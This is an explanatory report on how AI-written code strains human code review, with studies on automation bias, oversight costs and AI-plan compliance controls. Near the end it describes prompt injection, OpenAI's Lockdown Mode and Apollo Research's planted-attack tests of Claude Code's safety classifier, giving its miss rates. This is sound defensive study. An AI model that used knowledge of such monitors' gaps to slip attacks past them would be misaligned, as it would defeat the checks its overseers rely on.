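A developer opens a pull request, and one or more colleagues read the changed lines and leave comments. The developer revises the code until a reviewer accepts it, and someone then merges it into the shared codebase. The goals of review include finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge and sharing ownership of the result, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

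In the checkout example, a reviewer might notice that the new code charges for delivery twice when a customer uses a voucher. The reviewer also learns how the checkout now works and can fix it when the author is on holiday. The approval records the reviewer's name alongside the author's, so the company knows whom to ask when something breaks.

An AI code reviewer, a program that reads a pull request and posts comments on it, can help find the double charge. But a colleague who never opens the change learns nothing from those comments, and the program can't be held responsible for the code afterwards. Developers already seem to be learning less from review. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents said review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring than it did before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed.

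### The rules in use

Companies and open-source projects have adopted very different rules for AI-written code:

- The author must understand the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who mostly didn't reject code just because AI had written it. They wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would look after the code once it was merged.
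- A named person must approve every change. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require human review of all pull requests.
- Senior engineers must sign off on risky changes. A new way of taking card payments would need their approval, but a corrected spelling on the contact page would not.
- AI reviews the change first, and the author deals with its comments before asking a colleague to look.
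- Software approves low-risk changes by itself. Meta has built a system called RADAR to automate this kind of review.
- People must not review code at all. StrongDM, a security-software company, builds software with agents and tells them: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in which 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement, so at least half did both.

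The rule that authors must understand their code is the hardest to enforce. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 49% said they now more often met authors who couldn't explain a change, while 26% said less often. One reviewer described coaching an AI through the code's human author, who passed the review comments to it and took no responsibility for the result.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a way to enforce such a rule at AI laboratories. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The auditors would check only a sample, so the method could keep up with a large volume of code. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI developers that makes continued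 work depend on passing such a test.

To approve changes automatically, a company needs a reliable way to identify the low-risk ones, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A mistake in a two-line edit to the voucher discount could cost the furniture maker far more than a mistake in a 500-line redesign of its help pages.

### A company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

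Engineers reached the target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. Because the company had also grown, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

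| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review came from reviews with comments, while the share of pull requests that people approved without comment barely changed. If the company had 1,000 pull requests a month at the start, 110 of them got no human review. By the end, it would have had 3,100 a month, and about 990 would have had no human review, nine times as many as at the start.

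The reviewers kept up their careful work, but the amount of code grew much faster. In the same data, reviews with comments rose from 390 a month to about 650. The median reviewer still wrote about three of these a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less careful reading. A reviewer may study a change and find nothing wrong, or the AI reviewer may already have pointed out the small problems. But the company also saved time by having people review less. Before the surge, nine out of ten changes that received a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same measure for all merged changes peaked at around 66 hours, then fell because more of them avoided the slower human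 review. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose with its output, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues warn that the company was an unusually favourable setting, with many new repositories and no limits on AI budgets, so other companies may not double their output. Even with a smaller increase, they may still have the same trouble with review if output grows faster than the number of reviewers.

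### What the revert rate can show

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of pull requests. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, and nothing had taken the reviewers' place, engineers should have undone more changes as human review declined. He and colleagues treat the lack of an increase as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

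After merging AI-labelled code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, so the additional bug fixes are not a clear sign that they had to repair their own work more often.

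An engineer reverts a change only after somebody notices the harm and traces it to that change. That takes an hour if the new checkout rejects every credit card, but a security hole or a duplicate of an existing function may go unnoticed for years. Because AI makes code quick to write, engineers might also become more inclined to add a fix than to undo the original change. If so, the revert rate would become a weaker warning of problems just as people read less of the code.

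He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which makes bug fixes easier to count.

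The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate stays flat. Reverts per developer grew to about 1.4 times their earlier level, and the number of failures affects customers, whatever share of changes those failures represent.

The revert rate doesn't show why quality held up, either. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, newer models may have written better code, or the human reviewers may never have stopped many serious bugs. Any of these explanations would support the case for automation. But none of them would show whether enough of the company's engineers still understand the code, since a team can lose that knowledge long before it needs to undo a change.

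### Reviewers' own accounts

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers at a large multinational software company how their work had changed. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they emailed took part, and each question went to only some respondents. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the lead author did the research as an intern there.

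Of the 322 people who answered a question about the focus of their reviews, 71% said it had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This could be a good use of human attention, because if software catches misnamed variables, a reviewer has more time to ask whether a shop needs a new checkout at all. Several interviewees welcomed the change for that reason.

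Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% of respondents said they more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Reviewing only the design can also miss the faults that AI tends to introduce. An interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but interfered with how people viewed their mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. A reviewer who checked only whether the fix addressed the right problem would have approved it.

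Some things had become worse, but 47% of respondents said pull request descriptions left out needed context less often than before, while 20% said more often. AI is good at writing descriptions, though some interviewees complained that these explained what had changed but not why.

Most respondents also liked AI review. Some 82% had used AI to help them review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than people who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to look for help. A reviewer can also work faster and still fall behind, since someone who halves the time spent on each pull request but receives three times as many has 50% more work.

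AI review may increase the amount of code to review. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. At first, projects that adopted it received many more pull requests, and their maintainers had more to review. Human contributions later declined, but contributions from bots, mostly simple rule-based programs, stayed high. Maintainers dealt with people's pull requests faster than before and with bots' pull requests more slowly. A company whose employees write the code might see a smaller effect, since outsiders can't flood it with contributions.

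### Unreviewed code in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their review history, so researchers can count reviews without asking a company for access. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects and found that 61% received no review.

Much of that figure reflects differences between projects rather than people accepting AI-written code without checking it. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of people's got no review. Duma and colleagues' counts also imply that at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of people's.

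Among pull requests that received any review, however, people did all of the reviewing for 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work in these repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test. Someone who leaves such a comment is involved, but hasn't necessarily read the code critically.

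*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend to the one at He and colleagues' company. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written ones. Maintainers may have become more cautious after their first experiences with agents.

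But it is unclear who should count as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. In 21.5% of human-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was its author. Checking the work of an agent you started is partly like reviewing a colleague's code and partly like reviewing your own. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review is either more common or less common for agents' work than for human work, depending on how they count the developer who started the agent.

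Projects also seem reluctant to rely on AI review alone. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) looked at agent-written pull requests that had comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 45% of the 281 that only AI had reviewed and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. Human review didn't necessarily cause the difference, because maintainers may spend their time on changes they already want and leave the rest to AI.

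The open-source figures are a poor guide to how often companies review AI-written code, because volunteers work under different conditions from employees. Volunteers have no target for merged pull requests and can reject a contribution without explaining why to a manager. A project with one active maintainer may also have nobody to give a second opinion. The figures do show that human review can recover while agents keep contributing, at least where reviewers are free to slow the process down.

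### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had started requiring sign-off by senior engineers after a series of outages. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. If the Financial Times report is accurate, Amazon is a clear example of a company adding human review after AI-assisted work cost it money.

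Amazon's denial about the cause is fairly narrow, because AI can contribute to an outage without writing any code. For instance, an engineer might follow a chatbot's bad advice and change the wrong setting by hand. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their role. But the company knows its own rules, and a newspaper could mistake one team's practice or a manager's advice for a company-wide requirement.

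Public accounts don't settle whether the Financial Times or Amazon was right. If the Financial Times was right, a large company accepted slower work to avoid further losses, which supports the market view. If Amazon was right, it made no new rule and had no failure of AI-written code that would have prompted one. The episode is therefore weak evidence for either side, although people often cite it as proof that companies return to human review after an accident.

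### When review slows the work down

The best-documented company didn't protect human review when review became the bottleneck. It had set a target for merged pull requests, but the studies mention no target for how many changes people should read. The number of reviewers grew, but not nearly enough to keep up, and the company let software do much of the remaining review. Comments declined much more than silent approvals did. That partly fits the formality view, because an approval still leaves a name on record. But He and colleagues don't suggest that anyone wanted the approvals for an auditor, and the reviewers may have run out of time.

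Support for review was uneven at Newman and colleagues' company. Asked what had been done about review problems, 31% of respondents said they had seen more people or hours assigned to review, and 27% had seen management encourage it. Only 18% had seen a limit on the size or complexity of pull requests. One interviewee said they were expected to merge three pull requests a week. Another said leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and leave no time for review.

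Developers at that company most often favoured making authors check their own work before asking for a review. This saves reviewers time without adding to the budget, and it shifts some of the work back to the author. However, authors who want to merge quickly have a reason to rush the check.

The companies that know AI coding tools best seem to be reading less code. Bodkin and colleagues describe leading AI laboratories as moving away from human code review. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check the code and people handle exceptions. These are individuals' remarks, not measurements of how much code anyone reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents, and may be more willing than their customers to rely on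 them.

Reading less code can be sensible. Most changes do little harm if they go wrong, and a company that can undo a mistake in minutes has less reason to make every engineer wait three days for a reviewer. There is more reason to review code that handles payments or customers' private data, where the loss may be large or fall on other people. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output. The furniture maker could require a commented review for every change to its checkout, let software approve edits to the help pages, and count an engineer's checkout work as finished only once a colleague has read it.

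## How many errors reviewers catch and what review costs

A company that saves human review for its riskiest work assumes that reviewers will catch the errors there. Outside software development, the best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments in which researchers give professionals wrong AI advice and count how often the professionals follow it.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Automation bias can make people overlook a problem that the software didn't flag (an omission error) or act on its wrong advice (a commission error). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a strict way to measure commission errors. Each person first judges a case alone and then sees the AI's output. The researchers count only cases in which someone changes a correct judgement to match a wrong output, which excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway.

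Wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But radiologists might trust a better product more, which could make its rarer errors harder to catch.

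Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

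Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors had over 12 minutes per case, far more than the furniture maker's clerk has for a payment. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

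In the study closest to everyday review, doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, as cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

People can benefit from a tool even if they miss many of its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, the AI would improve average accuracy whenever it was right in more than about 26% of cases. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim that doctors do better with its product, even if they are poor at catching its mistakes.

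### Recruiters and lenders who ignore good advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided without AI, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

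Despite that warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against them. The EU AI Act relies partly on making reviewers aware of automation bias, but this result suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute their results to algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, people chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the AI. The AI's bias still affected their choices.

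A high rate of overrides is poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors. A recruiter who rejects 40% of a tool's recommendations at random will reject good and bad ones at the same rate. Buyers need to know whether the overrides fall mainly on wrong outputs.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examines 41 such policies. He argues that many of them rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people are mostly unable to do. In his view, these policies give false reassurance, so agencies can adopt faulty algorithms more easily, and both agencies and their vendors can avoid accountability for the harm.

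Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process before the agency could proceed. A business could adopt the evidence requirement by testing its reviewers before relying on an approval step. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) also quotes him as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

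Some of the research behind this pessimism may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the decisions and good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks that matched their real work. Other studies did find bias under those conditions, but it was much weaker.

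The mammogram experiment is an exception, since it gave radiologists their normal work and still found a large effect. Expertise seems to help, but not enough to prevent the effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an identification task, where cadets at the US Military Academy had an automation-bias rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The study measured only commission errors, so the cadets might have done worse at noticing what the AI had left out.

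### Conditions in which people do better

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tended to override risk scores when the scores were wrong. This is the best real-world evidence against Green's argument, and he acknowledges it himself. The workers could compare the score with the report about the family. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice needs another source, such as a call to the supplier, to make a similar check.

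Automated checks can also make human reviewers more useful by giving them some independent information about where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three unrelated AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial.

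Another approach is to get the reviewer's opinion before the AI can influence it. In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which the clinician and the AI diagnose the case separately, then the AI writes a synthesis of both assessments. This protects the clinician's first judgement, but the clinician still has to do the whole diagnosis, which limits the time a hospital could save.

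Reviewers also need an easy way to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If the furniture maker's clerk can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the extra work discourages refusals. A manager who complains about late payments has the same effect.

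Giving people fewer cases to review doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that, in some screening programmes, AI cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% while detection remained about as good. The same may not hold for payments or legal briefs, where nobody has run comparable trials.

### What a bank pays for oversight

Human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running cost of a bank's AI customer-service agent, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (summer 2026), as cited by Wei You Pan in The Business Times. Another 20% to 25% goes on tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge for computing.

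McKinsey bases these costs on its own analysis and its experience with clients, but doesn't say how many banks it studied, what the reviewers earned or how long each review took. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost. The percentages are best treated as a consulting firm's estimate for one kind of agent, since McKinsey notes that computing costs are significant for tasks like writing code.

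If the estimate is roughly right, halving the token bill would cut the agent's variable cost by 10% to 12.5%, while halving human oversight would cut it by 35% to 37.5%. Banks therefore have a strong financial reason to reduce review, whether or not the reviewers are good at catching errors.

A very rough estimate from McKinsey's other figures puts the cost of one review at $7 to $15. A conversational agent that brings in 2,500 new bank customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 per extra customer. McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs in this kind of work. The estimate assumes that 70% to 75% of the $2 pays for oversight. It combines figures from different examples, but it suggests that $25 is a reasonable price for a somewhat longer check.

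Two AI tools with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. If a company had 10,000 cases and each review cost $25, the difference would be $24,000.

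A more accurate tool can also raise the cost of each error reviewers catch. If a company pays reviewers a bonus for each error they find and errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger for reviewers to earn the same amount for the same checking.

### The buyer's calculation with measured rates

The earlier buyer's calculation used an invented catch rate of 60%. Suppose again that 1% of an agent's actions contain a serious error, each error costs the buyer $20,000 and each review costs $25. Catching every error would save an average of $200 per action, so a reviewer must catch at least 12.5% of errors to cover the cost of review. The table uses measured catch rates from Anthropic's test of coding-agent approvals and from the study of messages to patients.

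| Who reviews | Share of all errors caught | Expected saving per action |
|---|---|---|
| Coding testers | 13.6% | $27.20 |
| Coding testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About $10 |
| Doctors checking draft messages | About 25% to 33% | About $50 to $66 |
| Coding testers, after an automated check | 0.57% | $1.14 |

These results are only an illustration, because the error rate, the loss and the review cost are invented, and a catch rate from one kind of work may not apply to another. On these numbers, the testers barely cover their cost when they work alone, and they lose money once they are tired. After an automated check, review costs about 22 times what it saves, because the check missed only 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers caught just six of those.

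That last result would change if the losses were much larger. A $25 review after the automated check would break even at a loss of about $440,000 per error, which is realistic for a deleted customer database but not for most invoices. The review would also break even if having it on record were worth about $24 to the buyer, even though the reviewer would catch almost no errors. Otherwise, the review could cost no more than $1.14, which pays for about 80 seconds at $50 an hour.

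Reviewing fewer actions saves more per dollar spent if the company chooses the actions well. Cutting reviews at random reduces the cost and the savings by the same proportion. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, reviewing all of them after the automated check costs $250,000 and saves about $11,400. If the company can identify 200 actions that contain half of the remaining errors, reviewing only those costs $5,000 and saves about $5,700, even if the reviewers still catch only 5% of the errors in them.

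People can also add much more than $1.14 where software tends to miss a type of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI models checking clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions, and five kinds of remedy did not fix this. The doctors who reviewed patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a hospital would have more reason than a software team to keep a human reviewer after the automated check.

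### Designing review around what people catch

Reviewing by risk is the most direct way to save money. The furniture maker could have its clerk call the supplier whenever an invoice names a new bank account, and let software handle payments to accounts it already trusts. If 12 of the month's 600 payments go to new accounts and each call takes ten minutes, the clerk spends two hours on calls instead of the 100 hours needed to call about every payment. Pan's factors (customer impact, value, reversibility and uncertainty) would help the company decide which other payments deserve a call.

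A risk rule can't catch errors that nobody expected, so the company also needs to check a random sample of the payments it would otherwise skip. The sample mainly measures how common errors are. If the controller checks 30 payments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 payments without an error, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

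*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports combining review of AI-flagged cases with ordinary review. It simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, where AI can detect only some kinds of error. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it still missed other kinds. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well reviewers correct errors, not on measurements.

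Claude Code users seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts. Approving plans works best when the likely mistake is a misunderstanding of the task. But a plan to "pay all invoices due on Friday" could look sensible even if one of the invoices contained a fraudster's account number, so the furniture maker would still need to check new bank details separately.

The company can test whether any of this works by planting errors. It might add ten false invoices to the clerk's queue each month, stopping payment on any the clerk approves. If the clerk catches seven, the true catch rate could be from about 35% to 93%. The same performance over a year, 84 out of 120, narrows the range to roughly 61% to 78%. The company should also count the genuine invoices the clerk refuses.

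The tests could also show how much time a check needs. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of a financial statement, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. People may not improve at the same rate, but the furniture maker could measure the effect of time by giving its clerk 30 seconds per invoice one month and two minutes the next. If the clerk catches many more false invoices with two minutes, the finance director has a reason to shorten the queue before blaming the clerk for the ones missed.

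## Whether business controls reach individuals and small firms

A finance director can test a clerk by planting false invoices, but a joiner who runs her business alone can't test herself that way because she would recognise them. She also has no one else to approve payments and no IT department to read logs. She therefore depends heavily on what the vendor includes in her plan, and on whether that covers the features large customers asked for.

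### What each plan includes

The table compares seven plans from four vendors, with US prices per user per month, mostly on annual billing. The ChatGPT entries come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* and *Pricing*. The Claude features come from Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, and the Claude prices from *Claude Team vs Enterprise* (2026), an outside guide to Anthropic's May price list. The Google and Microsoft prices come from the companies themselves, and Microsoft's is the launch price.

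| Plan | Price and size | Audit logs | Admin-set permissions | Retention control | Compliance exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | $20; 2 seats or more | Not listed | Standard roles | Not listed | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Negotiated | Yes | Custom roles | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Team | $20 or $100; 5 to 150 seats | No | Company-wide settings | No | No |
| Claude Enterprise | $20 plus all usage; 20 seats or more | Yes | Role-based | Yes | Yes |
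| Google Workspace Business Standard | $14; 1 to 300 users | Yes | Admin settings | No Vault | No Vault |
| Google Workspace Business Plus | $22; 1 to 300 users | Yes | Admin settings | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business | $21 plus an office-software plan; up to 300 users | Depends on base plan | Depends on base plan | Depends on base plan | With a $10 add-on |

For a small buyer, the minimum number of seats can matter more than the price per seat. The joiner could get retention rules and exports from Google for $22 a month. To get them from Anthropic, she would have to pay for 20 seats, which is $400 a month before any usage.

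None of these columns is an approval step. Claude Code users on any plan can choose Manual mode and approve most actions themselves. Businesses pay more mainly to control other people's settings and keep records of what those people did, and someone who works alone has less use for either.

Records could still help the joiner in a dispute. Google's *Compare Business editions* lists Vault, a tool that lets administrators keep, search and export company data, in only one of the two Google plans in the table. In June 2026, Google added retention rules and litigation holds for conversations in the Gemini app (Google, 2026). If a user deletes a conversation that is on hold, administrators can still see it. Google also says that Vault logs any change to a retention rule and that nobody can edit that log. The joiner's records would therefore be more convincing than a chat history she could have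 trimmed.

But Vault retains nothing until somebody sets up a rule, and it doesn't cover AI features inside other apps, such as "Help me write" in Gmail. A company with a compliance officer would probably find this out before it needed the records, while the joiner might find out only afterwards.

### A restriction that spread and a record that didn't

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode reached consumer plans within four months of its launch on business plans. It protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to trick an AI system into following them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched on 13 February 2026 for the Enterprise, education and healthcare versions. It limits browsing to saved copies of web pages and switches off some features, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to extract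 private data. On 4 June OpenAI started extending it to personal accounts and ChatGPT Business. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* confirms that this includes the free plan.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, people with personal accounts can switch the feature off for a single chat, while administrators of larger workspaces assign it to staff by role. In both versions, users can no longer approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor. This fits the automation view, because a fixed limit replaces a person's decision. The mode doesn't stop hidden instructions from making an answer wrong, and it doesn't affect Codex's network access.

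It isn't clear that business demand brought Lockdown Mode to consumers. OpenAI designed it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, but said in February that it planned a consumer release within months. OpenAI may have built it because large customers wanted it, or may just have released it to them first.

OpenAI's compliance exports haven't spread in the same way. OpenAI introduced them in July 2024 (*New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*), and more than two years later it still restricts them to Enterprise and education customers, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. A two-person firm would also have trouble using them, because the platform keeps logs for only 30 days and a customer who wants a longer record has to run a system that continually downloads them.

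Other controls have moved part of the way:

- In April 2024 OpenAI listed single sign-on as an Enterprise feature, but ChatGPT Business now includes it.
- In May 2025 Google (2025) extended search and export of Gemini conversations to all its education editions. Business Plus and several larger editions already had them.
- In July 2025 Google (2025) offered Gemini activity logs to every Workspace customer with Gemini, but kept its security investigation tool for higher editions. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) opened Gmail logs to more customers that September.
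- Owners of an organisation on OpenAI's API can turn on audit logging themselves, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. A small software company can therefore record administrative changes without buying ChatGPT Enterprise.

### Why vendors share some controls and sell others

Microsoft offers small firms its Copilot AI but charges extra for many of the tools they would need to examine what staff did with it. Microsoft (2025) says that Copilot Business, its version for firms with up to 300 users, launched with the same capabilities as the $30 Copilot for larger companies. Microsoft sells small firms its Purview compliance tools, which include audit and legal search, as a separate add-on for $10 per user per month, with a half-price offer for some Copilot customers. At full price, a ten-person firm would pay another $1,200 a year.

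Regulation could spread controls further. The EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to design for human oversight whatever the size of the customer, so a small employer should get the same stop button as a bank. Employees may also spread controls if they get used to a safeguard at a large company and expect it when they move to a small one. That seems plausible for single sign-on, although OpenAI may have offered it just to satisfy the IT departments of mid-sized firms.

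The main reason not to add business controls to cheaper plans is that they help sell the more expensive one. A company with 60 employees can choose Claude Team or Claude Enterprise. A standard seat costs $20 on both, but the Enterprise fee includes no usage. Audit logs and compliance exports are among the main reasons to choose Enterprise, so companies would have less reason to choose it if Anthropic added them to Team.

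Vendors also want agents to work for long stretches without stopping. Anthropic says automatic approval makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours. It earns more from long runs on Enterprise plans, where customers pay for all usage, but it changed the default for individuals and small teams first, so usage fees don't explain that order well. Anthropic may have expected more objections from large customers, or more harm if something went wrong.

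According to Anthropic, Claude Code also prompts users on individual and Team plans who had already chosen another mode to switch to auto mode, but it does so only once and leaves their setting unchanged if they decline.

Many developers don't want more approval steps, though. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A vendor would conclude from this figure that few individual users want more prompts.

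### Measuring a protection that everyone gets

Individuals may get more from protections that work automatically. Claude Code's classifier checks commands for hobbyists and large companies alike, and in August Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team customers for the extra computing the classifier uses. Two outside companies, both working with Anthropic, tested the classifier, and Anthropic has published their results.

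Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code and where it was stored. Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were unusually malicious.

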